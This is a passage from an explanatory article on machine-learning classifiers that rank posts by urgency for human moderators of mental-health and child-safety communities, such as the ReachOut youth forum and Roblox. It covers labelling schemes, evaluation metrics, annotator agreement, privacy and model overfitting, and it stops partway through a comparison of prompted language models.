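# Machine-learning triage for human moderators in high-stakes online communities

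## What a triage classifier does for the moderators of a support forum

On an online peer-support forum, people going through a hard time write to others who have been through something similar. Some posts are urgent because a member may be at risk of suicide or in danger at home, but they appear in the same list as threads about exams and television. A triage classifier is a program that helps moderators, the trained staff or volunteers who read and reply to posts, find the urgent ones. It learns from examples that people have labelled, then sorts or ranks each new post by how urgently a moderator should see it. The moderator still reads the post and decides what to do.

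Much of this research grew out of one forum. ReachOut, an Australian non-profit that has supported young people since 1996, ran an anonymous forum for 14- to 25-year-olds from 2007 until it closed the service in June 2025. In the forum's busiest years, ReachOut employed several senior moderators full-time and trained new young volunteers every year to work beside them. *CLPsych 2016 Shared Task* (Milne, Pink and colleagues, 2016), the report on a research competition that used the forum's posts, describes the work of this "Mod Squad". Moderators spent much of their time encouraging people, pointing them to useful resources, congratulating them on a good week and keeping conversations going. Occasionally they redacted a passage that was too distressing for other readers or that revealed its author's identity. When a member might be at risk of harm, the moderator started an escalation procedure.

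That last duty was a legal one. Shortly before the closure, ReachOut told members in *Our Community Guidelines* that it was a mandatory reporter, which meant that it had to notify child protection, the emergency services or another authority if it learned that a young person was at risk. It also sent safety-check emails to members whose posts worried the staff, and members had to answer them to keep using the forum.

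*Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) gives counts that work out at about 43 posts a day from ordinary members in the four years to August 2016, and about 97 a day in the year or so after November 2016. The busiest week brought 1,063. Over the second period, the forum's classifier labelled 320 posts as crises, or roughly one a day. Moderators therefore had to find about one post in a hundred every day, when around 70 of the others needed no moderator. A moderator who reads posts in order of arrival may reach the crisis last. When the classifier was run over the archive, it put 382 earlier posts in its top category. Of these, 74 had never received a reply from a moderator, though some may have been mislabelled and trainees may have answered others.

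Posts on ReachOut's forum could wait longer for a moderator as staffed hours shrank. In July 2024 ReachOut listed moderation by staff and peer volunteers from 9 am to 11 pm every day. Its last guidelines listed only 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, so a post written at 6 pm on a Friday could wait 63 hours before any staff member opened it. For this reason, the guidelines directed members in crisis to helplines. A triage classifier cannot solve this problem because it can only rank posts for the moderators a forum already has. ReachOut also told members that even during staffed hours, moderators watched all posts for safety but could not reply to every one.

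### Green, amber, red and crisis

ReachOut's classifier gave each new post one of four labels. Researchers had first assigned these labels by hand to a sample of posts, using a flowchart to stay consistent. The definitions below follow Milne, McCabe and Calvo, and the example posts are invented.

| Label | Meaning | What the moderator does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The community can handle the post by itself | Nothing, unless they want to join in | "Exams done! What is everyone watching this week?" |
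| Amber | Important, but not urgent | Waits to see whether other members answer, and steps in if nobody does | "Still sleeping badly since I moved out. Bit better than last week." |
| Red | The author is probably in distress, or the post may upset vulnerable readers | Replies as soon as possible | "I've been crying all day and don't know who to tell." |
| Crisis | The author, or someone they know, is at risk of harm | Replies as soon as possible and, where appropriate, starts the escalation procedure | "I don't think I can keep myself safe tonight." |

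The labels describe what a moderator should do, not a diagnosis of the author. Amber is the clearest example. If a moderator steps in on every amber post, other members have fewer chances to help each other, which is the purpose of a peer-support forum.

Researchers often merge the labels into two groups, flagged (amber, red or crisis) and urgent (red or crisis). At ReachOut, the line between green and flagged mattered more in practice, because flagged posts that no moderator had answered went into a to-do list at the side of the screen. A red post wrongly labelled amber still appeared there, only lower down, while a post wrongly labelled green was left off the list.

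### Ordering, removing and replying

Charles, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2026), in *A Typology of Moderator Practices and Community Guidelines*, reviewed 52 online mental health communities and sorted their moderation by timing. Moderators check messages before other members can see them in premoderation, after they are public in postmoderation, and when somebody complains in reactive moderation. Most of the communities combined at least two of these. Triage like ReachOut's is a form of postmoderation. The post is already public, other members may be answering it, and the classifier changes only how soon a moderator gets to it.

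Automatic removal replaces the moderator's decision, at least at first. The gaming platform Roblox, which has many child users, uses both automatic removal and triage (Roblox, 2025). Its chat filter blocks phone numbers and other personal details without waiting for a person. Its triage system, Sentinel, looks for signs of grooming, the slow building of a child's trust for the purpose of exploitation. A filter would be of little use against grooming because each message may be harmless on its own. Sentinel compares messages with two collections, one of ordinary chat and one of conversations that moderators had already judged to endanger children. If a user's messages repeatedly resemble the second, the case goes to trained analysts, typically former FBI or CIA agents and other experts, who investigate and decide whether to report it. Users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and in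 the first half of 2025 Sentinel helped staff make about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

A third option, between these two, is software that acts by itself while people check a sample of its work. The British *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* take this approach to intimate images shared without consent. Software matches uploads against known images, and human moderators review "an appropriate proportion" of what it detects, a share that depends partly on how reliable the matching has proved. That may be reasonable for copies of a known picture, but it would be a poor way to handle a teenager's ambiguous sentence about not wanting to wake up, because there is no known original to match and the right response is a conversation.

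A third approach is to reply automatically, which ReachOut now does. Since a pilot in December 2024, it has offered Ask ReachOut, a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model that uses the organisation's own library of articles to answer questions. According to ReachOut, if a user discloses that they are at risk, an automatic message directs them to emergency or crisis services and the session ends. Like a triage classifier, the chatbot detects risk, but the first response comes from the software, whereas on the forum it came from a moderator.

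ReachOut has since closed the forum. Its closing notice, *Thank you for an amazing 18 years!*, attributed the decision to falling engagement as young people found support in other ways, and referred members to other moderated communities, including Kids Helpline's MyCircle and the SANE forums. The forum's last guidelines mention staff review and a report button but no classifier, so it is unclear whether the triage tool was still running at the end. ReachOut's human support now centres on PeerChat, a one-to-one text service with paid peer workers. In *Re-architecting PeerChat for on-demand mental health support*, Raydan and Smith (2026) reported that when PeerChat dropped bookings and let young people start a chat on the spot, more of them arrived in high distress and the team called ambulances and police more often.

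### Where else a missed post is dangerous

Moderators outside youth forums also need to reach the right message quickly. Supportiv, an American company, runs anonymous live chats in which a trained moderator joins a small group of peers. A model flags possible suicidal thoughts, and the moderator then asks the person directly about their intent. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) covers 169,181 of these chats from 2024. Suicidal thoughts came up in 3.19% of them, and the model detected the signs before the moderator in roughly four out of five cases. Everyone who worked on the analysis is a current or former employee of the company, and moderators made the final judgement on each case, so the speed advantage is better supported than any claim about how many people both the model and the moderators missed.

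General social networks are larger than support forums, and their moderators know the members less well. Facebook (2018) described a suicide-prevention process that was the same whether a friend had reported a worrying post or machine learning had found it. A trained employee reviewed the post, offered support options if the person seemed at risk, and in serious cases might contact local authorities.

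The problem also arises in forums for physical illness. *Moderators' Experiences of the Safety and Effectiveness of Patient Engagement* draws on interviews with the people who run an asthma community for the charity Asthma + Lung UK, where simple software flags spam and certain keywords. One staff member described having to approve or overrule each automatic flag, and looked only at posts that the software or a member had flagged. This makes sense for spam, but if a member describes a worsening attack in words that are not on the keyword list, someone else has to notice the post.

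### How to count a classifier's mistakes

A triage classifier starts from labelled data, meaning posts that people have already given the right label. Developers divide these into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they hold back to check it, because a classifier can do very well on posts it has already seen and badly on new ones. For the 2016 competition, the organisers released 1,227 labelled ReachOut posts, 947 for training and 280 for testing. They split them by date, so that every test post was newer than every training post, as in live use.

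Many classifiers give each new post a score, which is higher the more the post looks like the urgent examples. Sorting posts by score gives a ranking. Developers can also set a threshold score above which posts are shown to moderators as needing attention.

Suppose 100 posts arrive in a day and 5 of them are urgent. The classifier picks out 10 posts, 4 of which are urgent. The urgent post it ranked too low to pick is a missed post, or false negative. The 6 non-urgent posts it picked are false alarms, or false positives. Recall is the share of urgent posts that the classifier catches, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Precision is the share of its picks that are urgent, here 4 of 10, or 40%.

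F1 combines the two in one number, using the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.53

The ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean is closer to the weaker of the two figures, which stops a classifier from scoring well by flagging everything. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts handled correctly, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the example scores 93% because it also left 89 harmless posts alone, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95% and miss all five people.

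Each label has its own F1, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores. A classifier that scores 0.30 on crisis, 0.60 on red and 0.60 on amber has a macro-F1 of 0.50, however many posts carry each label. Milne, Pink and colleagues chose this measure for the competition because it gives the rare, serious labels more influence than their share of posts would. They left green out of the average because green posts are numerous and easy to classify.

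The base rate is how common a label is among all posts in real use, 5% for urgent posts in the example. It can differ from the share in a test set. Of the 280 test posts from ReachOut, 10% were urgent. On the live forum, the classifier labeled between 6% and 8% of posts urgent, though it makes mistakes, so the true share may differ. As urgent posts get rarer, precision falls even if the classifier is just as good at telling them apart, because there are more non-urgent posts that can trigger false alarms.

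F1 also obscures a trade-off that moderators would want to decide for themselves. If the threshold were lowered until the classifier picked 20 of the 100 posts, including the one it had missed, recall would rise to 100%, precision would fall to 25%, and F1 would drop from 0.53 to 0.40. The classifier would score worse, even though moderators would only have to read ten more posts and nobody in danger would go unseen. Milne, McCabe and Calvo accepted this trade-off at ReachOut by weighting the classifier towards recall. They also gave ordinary members a tool for adding urgent posts that it had missed.

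The balance shifts when the next reader is a police officer with a queue of cases. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Roblox (2026) said it had changed its threshold for sending reports to the national clearing house so that investigators would receive less "noise" from reports they could not act on.

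## Defining urgency and labelling posts

A classifier reproduces the judgements in its training labels, so people must define "urgent" before training one. At ReachOut, each label stood for the response a post should get. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) similarly describes the suicide-risk label that a psychiatrist gave each Reddit post as "a proxy for the intensity of response it warrants".

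Posts can be labelled by whether somebody ought to answer them that night, because people can judge this from reading a post. They cannot know whether the author will go on to attempt suicide, and even direct questions reveal little. *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019), the report on a later competition, cites a review of 70 studies which found that, among people who died by suicide while not in psychiatric treatment, 80% had denied suicidal thoughts when a general practitioner asked.

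### The ReachOut decision tree

Three researchers labelled the posts for the 2016 competition. ReachOut gave them its informal triage criteria, and together they agreed on labels for the first 200 or so posts. They then wrote down their reasoning as a flowchart of questions, which a judge works through until an answer determines the label.

| Question | Label |
|---|---|
| Might the author, or someone they know, hurt themselves or others? | Crisis if yes |
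| Is the author dissatisfied with ReachOut? | Red if yes |
| Is the author angry with another member, or negative towards them? | Red if yes |
| Is the author, or someone they know, distressed at the moment? | Red if the distress is severe or acute, amber if it is mild |
| Is the author supporting or advising another member? | Green if yes |
| Is the author following up on their own earlier red or crisis post? | Green if the post amounts to "thanks, bye"; red if things have got worse; otherwise amber |
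| Does the author discuss past distress or trauma? | Amber if yes |
| Would the author feel underserved without a reply? Would a reply do them good? | Amber ("underserved") or green ("all clear") |

Some of the labelling rules make sense only as instructions to a moderator. A member who is annoyed with ReachOut may be in no danger, but other members can't fix the problem, so the post is labelled red. A post comforting someone else is labelled green, even if it is full of alarming words.

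The phrase "or someone they know" means that a post saying a friend is in danger also counts as a crisis, because a moderator should act on it. The 2019 competition's labels described the risk to the person posting, and Zirikly and colleagues found that a number of the false alarms came from people asking for advice about a friend or relative. Some of these posts could be correct alarms under the first definition.

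In their 2019 evaluation, Milne and colleagues describe red as covering posts that may upset other readers, but none of the tree's questions addresses this. A judge who followed the tree would choose amber for a calm but harrowing account of an old trauma.

### The same five words in different threads

Suppose a member writes "still the same, thanks anyway". (The post and the threads below are invented.)

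The label for a reply that says "still the same" depends on what the member wrote earlier. If they had asked how to get a laptop to load a course page, the reply is green, because nobody is distressed and there is no earlier red or crisis post. If they had written two days earlier about crying every night since a break-up, that post was probably red, and the reply is a follow-up. It is close to "thanks, bye", but the problem has neither gone away nor got worse, so the label is amber. A judge who took "still the same" to mean that the member was still crying every night would have stopped sooner, at the question about current distress, and might have chosen red. If the earlier post said that the member did not feel safe alone, "still the same" means that they still don't, and the label is crisis.

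The judges could make these distinctions because the labelling software showed them each post in its place on the forum. Anyone who saw only the five words would have to guess, and the polite ending suggests a green label. A classifier that reads only the new post also lacks this context.

### How far the judges agreed

After the joint session, each judge labelled the remaining posts alone. Milne and colleagues then measured agreement on 977 of them, leaving out 22 that at least one judge had marked as ambiguous because they did not fit the flowchart. They used kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement people would reach by luck:

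κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the training set, 58% of posts were green, 26% amber, 12% red and 4% crisis. Two judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree by chance on 0.58² + 0.26² + 0.12² + 0.04², or about 42% of posts.

The three judges reached a kappa of 0.706, using Fleiss's version, which handles more than two raters. With that mix of labels, this means two judges agreed on about 83% of posts on average. Kappas for individual pairs ranged from 0.674 to 0.761. Milne and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though some researchers treat 0.8 as the minimum for reliable labels.

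Raters who think alike will agree more often, whether or not their labels are correct. *RSD-15K* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting suicide risk on social media, attributes its three annotators' kappa of 0.72 partly to their similar backgrounds. ReachOut's judges were colleagues who had written the flowchart together, so their agreement score of 0.706 may overstate how well a newcomer would do with the same instructions.

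Finally, the judges met to resolve their disagreements and agree on labels for the ambiguous posts. Each post got a single label, so the final labels don't show which posts the judges had disagreed on. A forum that labels its own posts would benefit from keeping each judge's original label.

All three judges co-wrote the competition report, and none took part as a moderator. This is a weakness, because moderators know the regular members and what an escalation involves, and a clinician may recognise warning signs that a computer scientist misses. But using outsiders meant that the moderators' own behaviour could later serve as a check. When Milne and colleagues ran the finished classifier on the pre-launch archive, they found that moderators had replied to 81% of the posts it labelled crisis, 76% of red, 65% of amber and 34% of green. The moderators had never seen the labels, and the classifier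 had not learned from their replies.

This suggests that the researchers' order of priority was about right. It is much weaker evidence that any single post's label is correct, because the averages could stay in that order even if many crisis labels were wrong, and moderators also reply to posts for reasons other than urgency.

### Post or person, content or author

Whereas ReachOut labelled posts, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) labelled people in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*. Their raters read Reddit users' posts to SuicideWatch, a forum for people who have suicidal thoughts or are worried about someone who does. They read each user's posts in batches of up to five and rated the user's risk for each batch as none, low, moderate or severe. The highest rating became the user's label. Raters were also told never to downgrade, so a user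 who wrote that they intended to die and later that they had changed their mind was still rated severe.

That rule suits a researcher who wants to know who has been at high risk, but it would keep a recovered member at the top of a moderator's to-do list indefinitely. Under ReachOut's decision tree, the label can fall, even to green, once the member has written back to say thanks and goodbye.

Shing and colleagues say that their four levels correspond roughly to green, amber, red and crisis, but datasets with similar labels do not necessarily combine well. One team in the 2019 competition added ReachOut posts to its Reddit training data and got slightly worse results. Zirikly and colleagues point out that the two datasets had different labelling instructions.

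Labels can also describe either the text or its author. Some datasets grade how harmful a post would be to readers, and Krishnan and colleagues warn that this is not the same as how much danger the post's author is in. For example, a message that thanks everyone for their kindness and says goodbye breaks no content rule but could be the most urgent post of the day.

### Experts and crowd workers

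Online crowd workers are a less expensive alternative to experts. Shing and colleagues compared the two groups' assessments of the same 245 Reddit users. The four experts, all volunteers, included a suicide prevention coordinator and a clinician in emergency psychiatry. Two of the experts received only the definitions of the four levels. The other two also received detailed guidance on what to look for: the person's thoughts, feelings, practical preparation, and circumstances such as a previous attempt or isolation.

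The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. It averaged 0.812 across all pairs of experts. The pair with detailed guidance reached 0.837 and the pair without it 0.768, which suggests that the guidance helped, though with only one pair in each condition, the difference could also come from the individuals. The unguided pair tended to rate users as higher risk. Of the 58 users the guided pair rated as low risk, the unguided pair rated 37 as moderate or severe.

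Crowd workers had the detailed guidance and had to pass a short test, but their alpha was only 0.554. Their combined label matched the experts' on 123 of the 245 users, almost exactly half. The direction of the errors matters more to a moderator than the total, however:

| Experts' label | Users | Crowd said none or low | Crowd said moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or low | 86 | 54 | 32 |
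| Moderate or severe | 159 | 19 | 140 |

The crowd flagged more than a third of the people whom the experts considered safe, and missed about one in eight of those the experts considered at risk. That could be tolerable for a first pass if an expert then checked the results. But a classifier trained only on the crowd's labels would learn to miss some of the people it is meant to find. These figures also depend on the experts being correct, which Shing and colleagues could not check because they had no health records or outcomes.

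The 2019 competition used crowd labels for both training and testing, so a high score means close agreement with the crowd. Zirikly and colleagues expected the expert labels to be closer to the truth, but they did not want teams to train on one kind of label and be tested on another. They also wanted to be able to afford new test data if they repeated the competition.

### When clinicians disagree

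More recent work suggests that an alpha above 0.8 is hard to reach, particularly for people at moderate or high risk. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) asked four psychologists from the suicide prevention unit of krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for young people, to rate 100 chat histories. The raters had trained together and kept discussing their approach between sessions. Their alpha was 0.91 for low risk, but 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high. They agreed perfectly on whether someone reported hearing voices, but much less (0.62) on whether someone was hopeless.

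In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025), five clinicians judged risk in 125 artificial journal entries, each in their own way, and rated their confidence. Kappa was 0.54 overall. The clinicians agreed completely on the 21 entries where they felt surest, but on the 42 where they felt least sure, kappa was 0.12, barely better than chance. Asking labellers how confident they are takes little effort and would show a forum which of its labels to distrust.

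Clearer instructions may close part of the gap. Krishnan and colleagues gave written criteria to two psychiatrists who had not helped write them. Neither differed from the other raters by more than one level, but the test covered only 20 posts. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger planned experiment, which will randomly assign health professionals, students and members of the public either to use their own judgement or to take a five-minute lesson and use a standard questionnaire.

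Labellers would probably still disagree to some extent whatever instructions they were given. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. Even after a 90-minute calibration session, agreement between them was poor on all eight scales, and they disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about most others. Interviews showed that they disagreed because their priorities differed. One looked first for anything that could cause harm, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third wanted more attention to culture and a plain reminder that the writer was an AI. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of these ratings represents nobody's clinical judgement.

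They were rating replies, not the urgency of posts, so the result does not carry over directly. But a triage label also reflects a view about the right response, and clinicians with different outlooks may well disagree about whether to step in or let other members help. A forum can settle this with a policy, as ReachOut did when it chose to let other members try to help first with amber posts.

### Random or hand-picked posts

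A random sample shows how common each label is, but it contains few of the most urgent posts. Even ReachOut's 947 training posts included only 39 crises. Researchers often choose posts deliberately to collect more of them. Thomas and colleagues took 25 chat histories from each risk level. Krishnan and colleagues looked for posts from the scarce levels, and 41% of their collection ended up in the most severe one. They warn that this share does not show how often such posts appear.

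Adding extra crisis posts to a dataset can help a classifier learn, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to how many alerts moderators will see each day. A forum therefore also needs to test the classifier on an ordinary, unselected run of posts.

### Consent and privacy

ReachOut's posts were already public, but labelling them created new information about the people who wrote them. Milne and colleagues worried that the labels would "single out the most distressed and vulnerable individuals among them". Being identified could cause those members serious distress and make them less willing to look for help again.

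The researchers did not ask members for consent. The dataset held 65,024 posts by hundreds of people, many of whom had visited the forum only to ask one question, and the researchers could reach them only through the forum. Australia's national rules on research ethics allow a waiver in such cases if the risk is low, there is no reason to think that people would have refused, and the benefits justify going ahead. The researchers argued that members who post in public seem comfortable with anyone reading their words, as long as the members stay anonymous. That argument is weaker for the labels, since a teenager may be happy for strangers to read a post but object to being listed under "crisis" in a research file.

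Anyone can paste a sentence from a public post into a search engine and find the original, so removing names would not have kept members anonymous. Stripping out enough text to prevent that would have left little to study. The organisers instead barred teams from contacting members, linking them to other accounts, passing the data on or publishing any example posts. The ethics committee's main remaining concern was that some members might use the same username elsewhere. The organisers also warned the labellers about the distressing material and gave them details of local helplines.

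For the 2019 competition, an ethics board ruled that research on the existing Reddit posts did not require consent. Zirikly and colleagues still replaced usernames with numbers and used software to mask names, email addresses and links. They then read 200 of the processed posts and found nothing that identified anyone. Each team also had to show that its own ethics board had approved the work.

Krisenchat obtained consent through its terms of service, which state that the service may use chats for research without identifying anyone. That is more than ReachOut's members were offered, but a 14-year-old who opens a crisis chat is unlikely to read the terms first. Holley and colleagues avoided the problems of consent and privacy by having a language model write the journal entries for their study. However, clinicians had picked the entries for seeming "passably human", and agreement on such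 texts may not match agreement on what people in distress write.

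## Building a classifier from a few hundred labelled posts

The organisers of the 2017 ReachOut competition supplied 1,188 labelled training posts, of which 715 were labelled green and only 40 crisis. Developers can build a classifier from the words of such posts alone, or add facts about the thread and the author. They can also start from a model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, or skip training and give a large language model written labelling criteria.

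### Weighted word counts

The oldest method turns each post into a list of word counts and ignores the order of the words. Very common words would swamp the list, so developers usually weight each count by how rare the word is, a scheme known as TF-IDF:

weight = times the word appears in the post × log(number of posts ÷ number of posts containing the word)

In a collection of 1,000 posts, each occurrence of a word that appears in 900 of them gets a weight of about 0.1, while each occurrence of a word that appears in 10 gets about 4.6. Many developers also count pairs of neighbouring words, because "not safe" and "safe" call for different replies.

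A linear classifier then learns one number for each word or pair. The number is positive if the word or pair tends to appear in urgent posts and negative if it tends to appear in other posts. To score a new post, the program multiplies each weighted count by its number and adds the results to a fixed starting value. Posts that score above zero are classed as urgent. Suppose, with invented figures and every weight set to 1, that the starting value is −1.0 and the numbers are +1.5 for "crying", +0.8 for "nobody", −1.0 for "exam" and −1.2 for "thanks". "Crying again, nobody knows" scores 1.3, so it is classed as urgent. "Exam done, thanks all" scores −3.2. "Still the same" contains none of the four words, so it scores −1.0 regardless of what the member means.

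A support vector machine is one way of choosing the numbers. It treats each post as a point in space and picks the boundary that separates urgent posts from the rest with the widest gap on either side. In a common variant, the boundary can curve. Because crises are rare, a program can avoid most mistakes by never predicting one. Altszyler, Berenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Using contextual information for automatic triage of posts in a peer-support forum*, therefore gave mistakes on rarer labels more weight during training. With 40 crises and 715 green posts, an error on a crisis counted about 18 times as much as an error on a green post.

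Word counts alone did poorly on ReachOut's data. Cohan, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Triaging Content Severity in Online Mental Health Forums*, trained a support vector machine on the words and word pairs in the 947 training posts from 2016. They tested it by cross-validation, splitting the posts into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Macro-F1 was 0.29, and F1 on crisis posts was 0.05. Cohan and colleagues blamed the small number of crisis examples.

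The method also treats every word as unrelated to every other. If "hopeless" appears in several crisis posts and "despair" in none, what the classifier learns about "hopeless" does not carry over to "despair".

### The thread and the author's history

Judges could label "still the same, thanks anyway" only by looking at what the member had written earlier. Developers can give a classifier some of this context as extra features. Cohan and colleagues added the words of the author's earlier posts in the thread and of the last three posts by other members. They tried windows of one to five posts and found that three worked best, because long threads drift off topic. They left out later replies because, in live use, the classifier runs before anyone has replied.

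Context raised macro-F1 on the competition's test posts from 0.348 to 0.385. Cohan and colleagues then added other features, including emotional vocabulary, the topics of the post and its number of views. They also gave the classifier a separate description of the last sentence, because some members write at length about an ordinary day and reveal the danger only at the end. That description alone raised the score by almost 0.03. With all the features, the classifier scored 0.472, and a vote among six classifiers with different features scored 0.505. The voting classifier still did poorly on crises, scoring 0.21 on them in cross-validation, and neither it nor any competition entry found the single crisis in the test set.

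Altszyler and colleagues used far more context in the 2017 competition. They began with 2,274 words and word pairs and added 141 features describing other aspects of the post, such as its emotional tone and the time of day. Another 384 features described the post's context. Some summarised the previous post in the thread and the author's own previous post there. Others averaged everything the author had written before, so that the classifier could detect changes from the author's usual tone. The rest came from a map of which members had recently mentioned each other.

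Classifiers with context tended to be better at separating flagged posts from green ones, and one of them had the competition's best score on that measure, 0.905. Altszyler and colleagues attribute the advantage to amber posts, many of which follow up on an earlier red or crisis post by the same author. But classifiers that used only the post itself tended to be better at finding crisis posts.

### Forty crises and 2,799 features

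The team entered 22 classifiers, five of which show how the extra features affected the results. The training posts were written between April 2015 and June 2016, and the test posts between August 2016 and March 2017.

| Classifier | Features | Macro-F1 in cross-validation | Macro-F1 on later posts | Crisis F1 on later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word meanings only | 50 | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.460 |
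| Selected features of the post | 107 | 0.479 | 0.445 | 0.484 |
| All features, straight boundary | 2,799 | 0.512 | 0.394 | 0.299 |
| All features, curved boundary | 2,799 | 0.535 | 0.384 | 0.246 |
| Vote of four classifiers with context | 514 | 0.580 | 0.392 | 0.241 |

A developer who relied on cross-validation would have picked the classifier in the last row, which had the worst crisis score of the five. Another classifier, with 575 features, fell from 0.556 to 0.291 and scored only 0.08 on crises.

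The usual explanation is overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training set. If there are more features than posts, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels exactly, even if they are randomly shuffled. With 2,799 features and 1,188 posts, a good fit to the training set is very weak evidence that a classifier will work on new posts. Across the 22 classifiers, those with more features tended to lose more performance between cross-validation and the later posts (a rank correlation of 0.52).

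Many of those accidents probably concerned particular people. Of the authors in the training set, 89% did not appear in the test set, so what a classifier had learned about their habits could not help it there. Ordinary cross-validation hides this problem because it can put one member's posts on both sides of the split. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an author's identity reveals about the labels on their posts, using 1,635 Reddit posts by 153 people. Annotators had marked each post for 24 circumstances, such as hopelessness or a lack of support. For the rarest of these, the odds that a post carried the label were 6.2 times as high if the author's other posts carried it. For the most common, they were 1.1 times as high. Developers can prevent a classifier from exploiting this in testing by keeping all of a member's posts on the same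 side of the split.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Crises made up 3.4% of the training posts but 10.5% of the test posts, and a classifier trained on posts where crises are rare will probably miss more of them when they become common.

But the small classifiers were not better at everything. The vote of four classifiers that did so badly on crisis posts tied for the best score on flagged posts. A forum could use a classifier with plenty of context to decide which posts go on the moderators' to-do list, and a simpler one to rank them.

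### Pretraining on the forum's unlabelled posts

The classifier with 50 features did well partly because it drew on unlabelled posts. Altszyler and colleagues had trained a small model on about 156,000 other posts from the forum to predict which words appear near each other. The model represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts, such as "hopeless" and "despair". The classifier used the average of these lists over the words in each post, so what it learned from a crisis post containing "hopeless" could carry over to posts containing "despair".

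A pretrained language model takes this further by also using word order and context. Howard, Maslej and colleagues, in *Transfer Learning for Risk Classification of Social Media Posts*, applied one to the same competition data in 2020, in four steps:

1. They started with GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that had learned from a large collection of books.
2. They continued its training on more than 150,000 unlabelled ReachOut posts, going through them three times. This could teach a model, for example, that "no worries" in an Australian post has little to do with worry.
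3. They ran the labelled posts through the model one sentence at a time and recorded its internal numbers. The average, highest and lowest values across the sentences gave 2,304 features per post.
4. An automated tool searched for the classifier that best predicted the labels from these features. It learned the finer categories in the judges' flowchart, such as "underserved", which the researchers then merged into the four colours.

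The classifier used neither the thread nor the author's history, yet it scored 0.572 macro-F1 on the 2017 test posts, well above the competition winner's 0.467. Most of the gain came from the second step, since GPT-1 without the forum posts scored 0.383. Scores generally rose with the number of unlabelled posts and had not levelled off when the posts ran out.

The classifier had almost as many features as the ones that overfitted in 2017, so the number of features cannot fully explain the overfitting. In a word-count model, most features are zero for almost every post, so the classifier learns about each feature from only a few posts. A pretrained model gives every post a value for every feature, and posts with similar meanings get similar values.

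Howard and colleagues then repeated the search for a classifier 20 times with the same features. The scores averaged 0.529 and ranged from 0.459, slightly below the 2017 winner, to 0.616. The published 0.572 came from a longer search, and a team should expect a lower score from a single day-long attempt. Choosing the run with the best test-set score would not solve this, because part of its lead would be luck.

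Shelat and colleagues estimated how large this kind of luck can be. If several versions are equally good and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best of k versions will appear better than it is by up to roughly

σ × √(2 × ln k)

When scores have noise of 0.007, picking the best of eight versions could add about 0.014 by chance. One method, run three times with only the random starting point changed, got macro-F1 scores of 0.596, 0.613 and 0.518 on the 24 circumstances. One popular adjustment, which concentrates training on difficult examples, beat the ordinary method on one run and lost on the next two. Of the 31 standard improvements tested on the Reddit data, only five held up.

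Pretraining on one forum also seems to have tied Howard's classifier to that forum. The researchers tested it on 179 Reddit posts that experts had rated for suicide risk. Random guessing averaged 0.25, and they set 0.336 as the threshold for convincingly beating chance. The ReachOut classifier scored 0.324. The version without the forum posts, which had done much worse on ReachOut, scored 0.402, though mainly by recognising people at no risk. Different labelling instructions may also explain some of the failure.

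Extra pretraining needs a large stock of posts from the forum. Shelat and colleagues had no such stock, so they used the competition's own text, which did not help. Adding posts written by a language model to the rarest categories did not help either. Of these posts, 16.8% opened with a phrasing that no real post used, so a classifier could learn to recognise the language model's writing instead of distress.

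### Written criteria instead of training

Current large language models can follow instructions, so a developer can describe the labels in a prompt, add a post and ask which label applies. The labelled posts are then needed only to check the answers. Krishnan and colleagues tested this on 516 posts they collected by hand from the Reddit forum SuicideWatch in one week of May 2026. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels derived from the Columbia scale, a standard clinical questionnaire on suicide risk.

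| Level | What the post shows | Appropriate response | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Mentions suicide with no sign of risk to the author | Make sure that information about help is available | 127 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a passive wish not to exist, with no plan | Talk to the person, make a safety plan, follow up | 54 |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning or urgency | Evaluate promptly and consider more intensive care | 123 |
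| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a farewell or immediate danger | Treat as a psychiatric emergency | 212 |

Unlike ReachOut's crisis label, this scale puts a post about a suicidal friend at the lowest level, so a forum that used the psychiatrist's prompt unchanged would give such posts low priority.

The prompt contained a short definition of each level, a few distinctions that clinicians look for, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Krishnan and colleagues compared several prompted models with OpenAI's moderation service. The service returns scores for self-harm content but has no severity levels, so the researchers chose their own cut-off points to convert its scores into the four levels.

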